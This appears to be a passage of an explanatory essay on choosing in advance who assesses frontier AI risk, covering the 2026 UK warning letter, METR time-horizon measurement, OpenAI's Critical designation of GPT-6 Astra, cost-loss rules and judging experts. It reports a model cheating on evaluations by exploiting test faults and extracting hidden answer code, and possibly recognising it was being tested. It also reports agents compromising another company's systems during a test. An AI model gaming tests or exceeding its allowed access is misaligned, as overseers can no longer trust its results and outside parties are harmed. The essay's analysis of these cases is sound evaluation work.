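# Choosing in advance who may issue authoritative assessments of frontier AI risk

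## What it means to choose an authority before a crisis

Designating an authority on frontier AI risk means deciding, before anyone raises an alarm, whose assessment of a danger will be the reference for governments, companies and the public. Frontier AI commonly means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This choice is needed because, when someone announces that one of these models is, or soon will be, gravely dangerous, officials cannot check the claim themselves, experts disagree about it, and the company that built the model holds most of the evidence.

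Britain met this difficulty at the end of November 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as directors of a research organisation inside one of his ministries. They believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, but were "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would suffice for much more capable systems. Their main worry was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. At Anthropic, the company's own model, Claude, did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Inc. Russia, a business outlet, reported these figures from the letter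 and added that much of the letter's data came from the developers' own internal estimates.

On the Saturday before he made the warning public, Burnham also asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Other governments did not have to share his reading. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports, alongside the British warning, that President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Even in London, the letter may have worked partly because of its timing. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it took both the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham worried about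 AI.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

An authoritative body is one whose risk assessments others have agreed beforehand to treat as the reference, whether or not they must act on them. Designation is the formal act (a law, resolution, charter or agreement) that gives a body this role before the risk claim arises. The British letter had influence without any such general agreement. Burnham chose to rely on it, but a minister or company that disliked its conclusion could easily set it aside. Designation makes that harder because those who accepted the assessor in advance have to explain why they now depart from its finding, although it does not make the finding correct.

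Designating an authority on frontier AI is complicated because the set of models that count as "frontier" changes every few months. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, as Inc. Russia reported from the same letter, and may never sell some of them. A body that can examine only products on the market will therefore miss the most advanced models.

A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, including the uncertainty. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, which also involves weighing costs and values. The reactions on 30 November 2026, the day Burnham's office published the letter, show that people who all take loss of control seriously can choose different responses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed training of the company's next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's leaders, according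 to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. The American congressman Greg Casar called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei still rejected a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the technology brings great benefits. Testing a model cannot settle how to weigh those considerations against safety. If an assessor tries to settle that question, anyone who dislikes the decision has a reason to attack the finding as well.

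Authority to assess a model is also distinct from power to stop it. Amodei's outline for legislation includes both independent safety testing and government authority to block models that fail it. One organisation could hold the first and another the second. Automatic triggers blur this division, because if a law suspends a model as soon as an assessor finds that it has a certain capability, the assessor in effect stops the model by reporting the finding. Lawmakers have then already made the judgement about costs and values in wording the trigger.

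### Why the choice comes first

Each side in a dispute has reason to favour the expert whose conclusion suits it. Before a claim arises, nobody knows which side an assessment will help, so rivals can compare candidates on competence and fairness. Afterwards, the leading candidates have usually stated their opinions, so choosing one of them amounts to choosing a conclusion. This argument rests on incentives, and the nearest evidence for it comes from crises outside AI.

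*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for Chatham House, a policy institute in London, compares the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. It concludes that decisions could come quickly when people recognised an authority as legitimate, and that responses fragmented or stalled when people contested it. Its example of failure is COVID-19, when expertise became politicised and people quarrelled over the origin of the virus. But COVID-19 also shows a limit of choosing an authority in advance. The World Health Organization already had a procedure for declaring an international emergency and used it in January 2020, yet governments still responded differently, from largely voluntary measures in Sweden to mandatory quarantines in China. Part of that divergence was over how to manage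 the risk, and agreeing on who should assess it could not have removed that part.

A more mundane reason to choose early is that access takes time to arrange. An outside body needs agreements with the developer, secure equipment and trained staff before it can examine a model, and the developer can refuse. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might deny the institute their new models. An official who first asks for access on the day of an alarm has very little time to bargain with a company that has a stake in the result.

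The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was then newly established, yet Wilkinson and colleagues credit its technical reputation with enabling it to coordinate the response. This suggests that a body can be useful in an emergency without a long history, as long as it has been set up beforehand.

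Lawmakers in a hurry also tend to adopt proposals that somebody has already written. gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by an advocate of AI safety policy, gives three American examples:

- The Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank rescue of 2008, passed within days, on terms built largely around a short Treasury proposal from months earlier.
- The cyber incident reporting act of 2022 drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public.
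- The PATRIOT Act, passed within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, took up surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support.

The post connects these cases to the political scientist John Kingdon's account of policy windows, the brief and unpredictable periods when major change becomes possible. People who have refined their proposals and built relationships before a window opens have a disproportionate influence on what passes.

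gabsherm presents this as a hypothesis, and three cases chosen because a prepared text won cannot show how many prepared texts nobody ever took up. In all three, moreover, the winning text came through relationships inside government, which is little comfort to outsiders with a good draft. An international example points the same way. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, an American-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The pattern seems plausible enough to plan around. It does cut both ways, because a draft that names a poor assessor could pass as quickly as a draft that names a good one.

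### The Chatham House proposal and the main objection

In a March 2026 paper, Wilkinson and colleagues start from the view that binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible in present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first, public institutions lack enforcement power and technical capacity, and private investment far exceeds public budgets. A crisis could briefly lower these barriers. Governments would then work mostly through existing mandates, forums and emergency procedures, since crises speed up the use of such mechanisms but rarely create them.

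From this they conclude that governments should give national AI safety and security institutes formal crisis-response mandates in advance, going beyond advice and monitoring. These institutes already test models jointly and have agreements with developers that provide access other bodies lack. The proposal requires politicians to resolve competition between national authorities and secure the institutes' funding and political legitimacy. A separate recommendation would give governments themselves emergency powers, including rapid demands for data and temporary restrictions on operations. These powers would take effect under pre-defined conditions and remain subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny.

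The proposal goes beyond designating an assessor, since an institute with a crisis-response mandate might also help to contain an incident. A government could accept only the designation. The paper attributes the relatively effective response to the 2008 financial crisis to existing institutions, but also to harm that struck all major economies at once, well-understood causes and concentrated authority. Three case studies cannot separate these influences. All three also concern harm that had already begun, whereas a warning that a model will become dangerous next year comes with no visible losses and no agreed cause. An assessor has more to do in that situation, but past crises offer less evidence about it.

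The most serious objection to early designation is that it may lock in the wrong body. People must choose when they know least about which dangers will matter and which skills the assessor will need, and bodies that gain a central role tend to keep it. The G20 and the Financial Stability Board, which rose to prominence after 2008, remain central to financial coordination almost twenty years later, although developing economies had little say in the rules that followed the crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues report this themselves, along with critics' complaint that the emergency response entrenched the dominance of technocrats and financial regulators.

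A suitable body can also become unsuitable. By November 2026 the American government's centre for assessing AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared this would politicise the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring more prominence and money. If other countries had agreed two years earlier to treat the centre's assessments as authoritative, they would have been relying on a body that no longer published its research.

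Waiting for a crisis has also worked reasonably well, and it lets governments design an institution for a danger they have seen. In October 2026, a former OECD chief of staff wrote in IPS Journal that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. In such cases, the writer argues, governments focused on the problem at hand and what the new body needed to do.

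But both examples are bodies that coordinate policy or set standards over many years. A claim that a model now in use can disable a power grid must be assessed within days, and no government can found an institution in that time. The objection is therefore stronger for dangers that develop slowly, where a later and better-informed choice may still come in time. Even then, declining to designate anyone leaves the role to the developer or to whichever adviser is closest to the minister. The sensible response is to designate an authority with a review date and stated grounds for withdrawing the designation. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best to agreement reached ahead of time.

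### The five tasks and the candidates

Anyone who sets up an authoritative body has five tasks, and their order matters because each choice narrows the next. The first is to sort the claims that the body will judge into three kinds. A rapid yes-or-no prediction is a claim that a specified event will or will not occur within a short, stated time, so it can soon be checked. A slow, contested risk unfolds over years, divides qualified experts, and has no single early event that would settle the question. The warning in the British letter is largely of this kind. A threshold claim is a claim that a model has or lacks a capability defined in advance as dangerous. Each kind needs different expertise, so the founders must sort the claims before the second task, which is to decide who counts as an expert. Third, they choose a host, the organisation that will house, pay and protect the assessors.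 Fourth, they write a mandate that sets the body's questions, access to evidence and deadlines. The fifth task is to issue assessments when an alarm comes.

At the end of 2026, the candidates to host the authority include national public institutes such as those in Britain and the United States, the scientific panel the EU set up by law, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal. Private candidates include industry-funded bodies, outside auditors like those provided for in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, and third-party evaluators, which test models developed by other organisations.

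## Deciding what kind of claim the body will judge

"A magnitude 7 earthquake will strike this region within a week" is a short-term yes-or-no prediction, while "AI could escape human control within a decade" describes a slow, contested risk. They differ in how soon anyone will know the answer, how many past cases exist, how clear the event is, how far experts disagree and how much harm waiting could do. These differences affect how fast an authoritative body must work, who should sit on it and what form its statements should take.

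### Rapid predictions and slow, contested risks

Everyone will be able to see within a week whether the earthquake prediction was right, so an assessment that arrives later is worthless. A body that judges such claims needs a few members on call and a procedure they have practised. The claim about AI has no comparable deadline, so its assessors can take months. But they have to report again at regular intervals, because evidence keeps arriving and no early event will show whether they were right.

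Past cases let people check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If forecasters gave a 20% chance on a hundred occasions and the event followed on about twenty, founders have a good reason to appoint them. Insurers can likewise check a model of flood risk against flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts, that catastrophic AI risk offers no such check. The catastrophes have not happened, good records of near misses are scarce, and the models are meant to help people avoid the outcomes that would validate them. Founders therefore need members from several disciplines who can find the weak assumptions in each other's work. The body also has to explain its reasoning in its statements, since readers have no track record to judge it by.

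An earthquake prediction can specify a magnitude, an area and a date, which leaves little to argue about afterwards. A prediction that an AI model will "escape human control" might mean that it will copy itself to an outside server for an hour, or that nobody will ever be able to switch it off again. Two experts who both put the chance at 10% may therefore have different events in mind. A body that judges slow risks will spend much of its time on definitions, and it should estimate the chance of each scenario separately.

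Experts can disagree about a rapid prediction too, but the event soon settles it, while disagreement about a slow risk may last for decades. The panel behind the National Research Council's *Predicting Earthquakes* (1976) had to judge how close American seismologists were to predicting earthquakes at all. That was a slow, contested question, even though each individual prediction is a rapid one. The panel's members held a wide range of views at the start, and its chairman wrote that even those most opposed to prediction grew more optimistic as they deliberated. Thirty years later there was still no proven method for predicting earthquakes minutes to months ahead. A mixed membership is still worth having, but agreement among the members is weak evidence that they are right. Their statement should record who still disagrees and why, and what new evidence changed other members' minds.

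The harm from waiting is easy to misjudge when a risk develops slowly. A month's delay usually does little harm and may bring better evidence, so each further month seems acceptable. Meanwhile, developers train new models, and some precautions take years to prepare. If the body waits for its members to agree, it may not publish until the harm has begun, so it should publish what it can on a fixed date and say how uncertain its findings are.

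### Sorting claims about AI

Three claims that officials could plausibly face show how the sorting works.

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it | Useful form of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents are attacking a company's systems now | Rapid yes-or-no | Logs and network traffic, within hours or days | Yes or no with a probability, and the time of the next update |
| A model can break into well-protected systems without human help | Threshold | Tests of the model, within days or weeks | Has it, lacks it or cannot be ruled out, with the test conditions |
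| AI could escape human control within a decade | Slow, contested | No single early event | A range of probabilities for each scenario, with reasons for disagreement |

The claim about an attack concerns the present, so it is not strictly a prediction, but it belongs with the rapid claims because evidence can settle it quickly. One incident tends to produce claims of all three kinds. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while running a cybersecurity test. Whether the agents had broken in was a rapid claim for investigators with access to the logs to check. Whether the same model could defeat stronger defences was a threshold claim, and whether the incident made a general loss of control more likely was a slow, contested one. A minister who asks "Is AI out of control?" on the day of such an attack needs a separate answer on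 each claim, and the first answer should not be delayed until the others are ready.

The claim about the coming decade has a date, so it will eventually prove true or false, but too late to help anyone deciding on precautions. Experts disagree even about the present. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far AI is speeding up research at one developer. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the gain. Data from another company can support a calmer reading. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in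 March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such internal data that popular forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

Assessors can make this dispute more tractable by drawing checkable short-term predictions from it. One such prediction is that agents will complete at least 60% of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks by June 2027. If it fails, those who expect rapid automation will need to explain why. The result would not settle the claim about the decade, because a model could do most research tasks and remain under control, or escape control without being good at research.

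### Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on how someone worded the threshold and measured the model, even though threshold claims look like rapid yes-or-no claims. Jackson and colleagues observe that most thresholds are qualitative, and give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which is too vague for consistent enforcement. Using a number does not necessarily solve the problem. California's law SB 53 sets its bar for catastrophic risk at events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That defines the harm quite clearly, but no test of a model can show how many deaths it will cause, because the harm depends on who uses the model and how well the target defends itself, as well as on the model's capabilities.

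METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. To calculate it, METR's researchers give a model software tasks that people have also done, and measure each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. This seems to offer a clear number for use in law, and a lawmaker might reasonably consider a threshold of, say, 40 hours, or one working week.

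METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol depended on how the researchers treated these attempts.

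| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Sol would have been below a 40-hour threshold on the standard method and above it on the other two. Each method has some merit. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might still be able to, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a fault in a test is also a skill, and a worrying one in a model that might attack computer systems. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but in Sol's case it removed all the data for several of the longest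 and most informative tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that Sol was roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the standard method. The choice of scoring could therefore make the same model look unremarkable or extraordinary.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of the Critical level for AI self-improvement, the highest in OpenAI's own rules, because the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had a legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on non-public information. METR changed no conclusion at OpenAI's request, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's conclusion about Sol may well be correct, but the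 phrase "below the threshold" does not convey how much it depends on expert judgement.

Uncertainty in METR's estimates had grown quickly. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom on the standard method, and almost 900 times the bottom when the cheating attempts are excluded. METR's update of November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warned in its title that capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new tasks also exposed weaknesses that a horizon measured in hours can hide. METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful,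 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model can be strong on tasks that a computer can mark and weak at deciding which research is worth doing, so an assessor has to know which of these abilities the threshold concerns.

Even reliable measurements in hours can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An official who sees a model get halfway to a threshold cannot assume that the second half will take as long as the first.

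### How OpenAI came to declare GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model at the High level of capability to have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them with no human involvement. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

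On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out this level for Astra, then an unreleased model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra did meet it, the first time the company had put any model at this level.

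The evidence gathered over these 25 days shows why the answer took time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have been trained on the answers, so its staff assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer, and in the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

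These demonstrations are impressive, but getting from them to "Critical" still required judgement. The published examples concern browser software and one operating system, while the first condition refers to "many" critical systems. In September, OpenAI also explained the threshold in terms of what Astra can do "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step. The formal condition doesn't mention tools, and "without human intervention" is arguably stricter than having nobody guide each step. OpenAI also noted that its test results reflected the access it gives to selected security professionals, not the standard version of the product, so an assessor who tested the standard version might honestly have reached a different answer. A statement about a threshold should therefore name the version of the model, the tools it had, the test and the result.

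Sol and Astra also show that it is harder to establish that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A working attack on a browser is good evidence that a model can attack browsers. A model that fails may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it poor tools or too little time, or it may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. The last explanation is plausible because METR saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A body that may only answer yes or no will be tempted to report a failed test as a "no". "Cannot be ruled out" is a useful third answer if its consequences are agreed beforehand. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI was already tightening security around Astra on 7 August and pausing internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

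Jackson and colleagues give a more general reason for leaning this way. Enforcing a threshold may call for cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, while a rough or lower-bound estimate may be enough to decide which safeguards to work on first. Any analysis covers only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so its total is likely to be too low. This matters more when officials want to declare a model safe than when they want to compare two precautions.

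### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

Suppose an assessor uses a test for a rare danger that is real on 1 in every 1,000 occasions. The test detects 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless occasions. When the test raises an alarm, the probability that the danger is real is about 1.8%, though many people would guess about 90%.

Over 100,000 occasions, the danger is real 100 times, and the test catches 90 of these. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 harmless occasions, or 4,995 times. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are therefore correct. Bayes' theorem, which Matthews (2025) applies to cancer screening, gives the same result. The odds of danger before the test are 1 to 999. An alarm is 18 times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not (90% versus 5%), so the odds after an alarm are 18 to 999, a probability of about 1.8%.

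If a second test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability would rise to about 24%, but only if the two tests made their errors independently. Two assessors who use the same tasks, or rely on the same figures from a developer, will often make the same errors, so the second alarm would add little evidence.

Whether to act on a 1.8% chance depends on what is at stake. Weather services use a simple rule. Taking a precaution costs C whether or not the event happens, while doing nothing costs L, the avoidable loss, with probability p. Acting is cheaper on average if C is less than p × L, so people should act when p exceeds C/L. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, written for the European weather centre, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the chance is above 10%.

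If the loss is 100 times the cost, the threshold falls to 1%, and it is right to act on the alarm even though it is false 98 times out of 100. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, the 100,000 occasions work out as follows:

- Never acting costs 10,000, from 100 unprevented losses.
- Always acting costs 100,000.
- Acting on each alarm costs 6,085, of which 5,085 goes on precautions and 1,000 on the ten dangers the test missed.

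The alarm makes a difference because, without it, the chance was only 0.1% and the precaution would not have been worth taking.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the precaution prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 2% and acting is no longer worthwhile. If the danger is real only once in 10,000 occasions, the chance that it is real after an alarm is about 0.2%, which is also too low. Nobody knows this base rate for frontier AI, so an assessor should show how the conclusion changes across the plausible values. Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, allows for such uncertainty when he compares the loss an action prevents with its cost, and he distinguishes between possible actions. In AI, a probability too low to justify stopping a model's development may still justify cutting the model off from the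 internet for a week.

People who have sat through several false alarms may ignore the next warning. The simple rule leaves out this loss of trust, but *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds it to the calculation. The rule minimises the average loss, which makes sense for a city that decides every winter whether to grit its roads but is less obviously right when a single loss could be ruinous. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, therefore looks at the spread and the extremes of losses as well as the average.

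Under this rule, the authoritative body estimates p, while governments and companies decide on C and L and will not all have the same ratio. *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, from the American weather agency NOAA, notes that someone who receives a probability can choose the level at which to act, while someone who receives a single yes-or-no forecast has to follow it. If the body publishes only "alarm" or "no alarm", it chooses one ratio for everyone. It should publish the probability as well, even for a rapid claim.

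### The asteroid comparison

A well-known argument treats AI risk as if it were a rapid, checkable prediction. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Tegmark (2023) asks readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He expects humanity would rush to deflect it. He cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance, but says the most influential responses were denial, mockery and resignation. The title refers to a film in which politicians and the media ignore scientists who have found such an asteroid. Tegmark made the same comparison in a later interview with TIME.

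He is right about neglect. The cost-loss rule does not require certainty, and 10% is an enormous probability for a loss as large as extinction. Several of the excuses he lists are as bad for AI as for an asteroid. A danger is no less likely because it is some years away or because other problems are also pressing. Anyone who rejects the warning has to argue that the probability is far lower than 10%, or that the proposed precautions would fail or do great harm.

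The comparison fails because the two probabilities are produced in different ways. Astronomers compute an asteroid's orbit from its observed positions and well-tested laws of motion. Observatories in rival countries can take their own measurements and repeat the calculation, and the estimates normally converge as observations accumulate. The AI researchers' 10% summarises opinions rather than the results of a comparable calculation. The systems in question do not yet exist, and the researchers may disagree about what those systems will be like and what would count as losing control of them. A survey is a reasonable way to find out what researchers believe, but surveying more of them does not make the estimate more accurate in the way that another month of telescope observations would.

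"There is no asteroid" is a weaker excuse in astronomy than in AI, because a person who denies a real asteroid can be shown its orbit. Qualified people still disagree about whether AI will escape control, and no agreed method can yet settle the dispute. Tegmark does offer arguments, notably that an AI better than people at designing AI could improve itself very quickly, but a reader can accept that one and still doubt that the result would be uncontrollable. The film was originally a satire on the response to climate change, and much of its clarity comes from replacing that slow risk with an object on a collision course.

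An asteroid's path also doesn't depend on what anyone says about it, whereas a warning about AI may lead developers to change what they do. If no disaster follows, both those who gave the warning and those who dismissed it can then claim to have been right. The scientists in the film have a workable plan for deflection, but Tegmark concedes that researchers have no trustworthy plan for controlling superintelligence and need more time. This makes any estimate of the loss a given precaution would avoid less reliable. The downsides of precautions are also harder to assess for AI, as Amodei's objections to a full pause show.

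The closest AI has to a computed orbit is a threshold test that outsiders can repeat, but unlike astronomers, they depend on companies for access. OpenAI's new set of 20 flaws is internal, so others can repeat the work only if the company shares both the set and the model. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Readers outside the two organisations could compare her reading with the published conclusions, but not with the evidence behind them.

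## Judging who counts as an expert

Suppose two specialists give a minister opposite answers on whether a new AI model could escape its developer's control. The minister doesn't understand the technical arguments well enough to tell who is right and has no time to learn. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether novices in this position can make a justified choice while remaining novices. The founders of an authoritative body face the same problem, because most of them are officials rather than AI researchers. They can ask a respected scientist to pick the members, but they must then decide which scientist to ask.

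Goldman distinguishes a real expert from someone who merely has the reputation of one. In his strong sense, an expert holds many true beliefs about a field and can use them to answer new questions. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, but may be wrong about the main questions. Nobody can yet show that they are an expert in the strong sense on whether AI will escape control within a decade, because the answer isn't known. Founders can look for people who know the evidence well, but should not present them as experts in the strong sense.

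Three invented candidates will help to test the various criteria:

- A safety researcher at a nonprofit has spent three years testing models for dangerous abilities. Donors who worry about an AI catastrophe pay her salary.
- An engineer at a leading AI company helped to train its newest model and owns shares in the company.
- A professor of computer science became famous for earlier work on machine learning. He thinks fears of losing control are exaggerated and has not worked with the newest models.

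Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as degrees and references, their interests and biases, and their past records.

### Judging arguments from outside

Much of a technical argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check it from personal knowledge. A minister may understand the sentence "the model recognised that it was in a test" without knowing whether it is true. But a novice can watch how experts respond to each other's arguments. If a professor answers every point a safety researcher makes, and she cannot answer his, that is some evidence that he knows the subject better. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick and polished answers, since a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing much.

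The philosopher Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a more specific warning sign, dialogic irrationality, in which an expert repeats a claim without answering a rebuttal of it. In her example, a person who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist lists a series of fossil ancestors of the whale, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that the denier has not answered the rebuttal.

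The same test works on AI. If the professor says that models only repeat their training data, the safety researcher might reply that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra used two previously unknown software flaws. He could answer that these flaws closely resembled known ones. That would be a proper reply whether or not it is correct, but repeating his original claim would not be. She has to meet the same standard if he points out that a model in one of her alarming experiments had been instructed to pursue its goal at any cost.

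This catches evasion, but two honest experts can keep answering each other without helping the minister choose between them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up the problem as Goldman framed it, because assessing experts in this way will not reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement. That is a fair warning for a minister who has one afternoon to judge two experts, but founders are in a better position because they have months, can pay people to investigate candidates, and can appoint several people who disagree.

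### Credentials and contact with the work

Anderson ranks people by expertise, from lowest to highest: laypeople, people with a science degree, scientists with doctorates in other fields, those trained in the field, active researchers in it, and leaders whose work others build on or who have won major prizes. She also considers honesty, looking for problems such as conflicts of interest or a history of misrepresenting opponents, and responsibility, looking for signs such as willingness to share data and submit to peer review. Finally, she asks whether trustworthy experts agree. Using climate change as her example, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply these criteria.

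That seems optimistic even for climate science, since people need to know which journals and reviews to check to find out what a field agrees on, and few schools teach that. In frontier AI, the ladder can also rank people in the wrong order. The professor would stand near the top because of older work. The engineer might have no doctorate and, because the company keeps its methods secret, would have few publications and do badly on data-sharing. The safety researcher may publish most of her results as online reports that no journal has reviewed. Yet she and the engineer know far more than the professor about what the newest models do. Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts agree, but an official with a decision to make often cannot do that.

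The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans offer a distinction that fits this case better. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a specialism, while those with only interactional expertise cannot, but know its language well enough to discuss the work competently with those who can. Reading is rarely enough to learn that language. In *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, Collins notes that people usually learn it by working close to the practice, which usually means contributing to it.

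By this standard, the engineer has contributory expertise in training models and the safety researcher has it in testing them. The researcher may also have interactional expertise in training if she talks regularly with people who do it. The professor has contributory expertise in an older kind of machine learning. Founders can find out whether he can also discuss the new kind competently by asking practitioners to spend a day with him. Collins and Evans hold that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism, and that people without formal qualifications may have real expertise from experience. "AI expert" is therefore too broad a description to use as a basis for appointing anyone. For example, none of the three candidates has contributory expertise in running a power grid, and a control-room engineer who has it may be the best judge of whether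 an AI attack on the grid would succeed.

Collins and Evans also observe that scientists a step away from a dispute often become certain sooner than those involved in it. Those involved keep hearing counterarguments, while their colleagues elsewhere get a simplified account. A candidate's confidence may reflect distance from the evidence, so founders shouldn't count it in anyone's favour.

### Interests and biases

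If one expert has a clear reason to be biased and the rival has none, a novice who knows nothing else should trust the rival more. Goldman supports this with research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may be because companies choose to fund studies of drugs that already look promising. Even so, knowing who paid for a study would have helped a reader guess its conclusion.

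All three candidates have interests. The engineer's are obvious, but they could bias an assessment in either direction. A warning may bring regulation that lowers the value of the company's shares, or it may make the company's product look impressively powerful. The safety researcher's organisation would lose donors if people stopped worrying about catastrophe. The professor has told many audiences that the fears are exaggerated and would be embarrassed to change his mind. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove most people who have studied a frontier model closely.

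Founders can instead match each candidate to a role.

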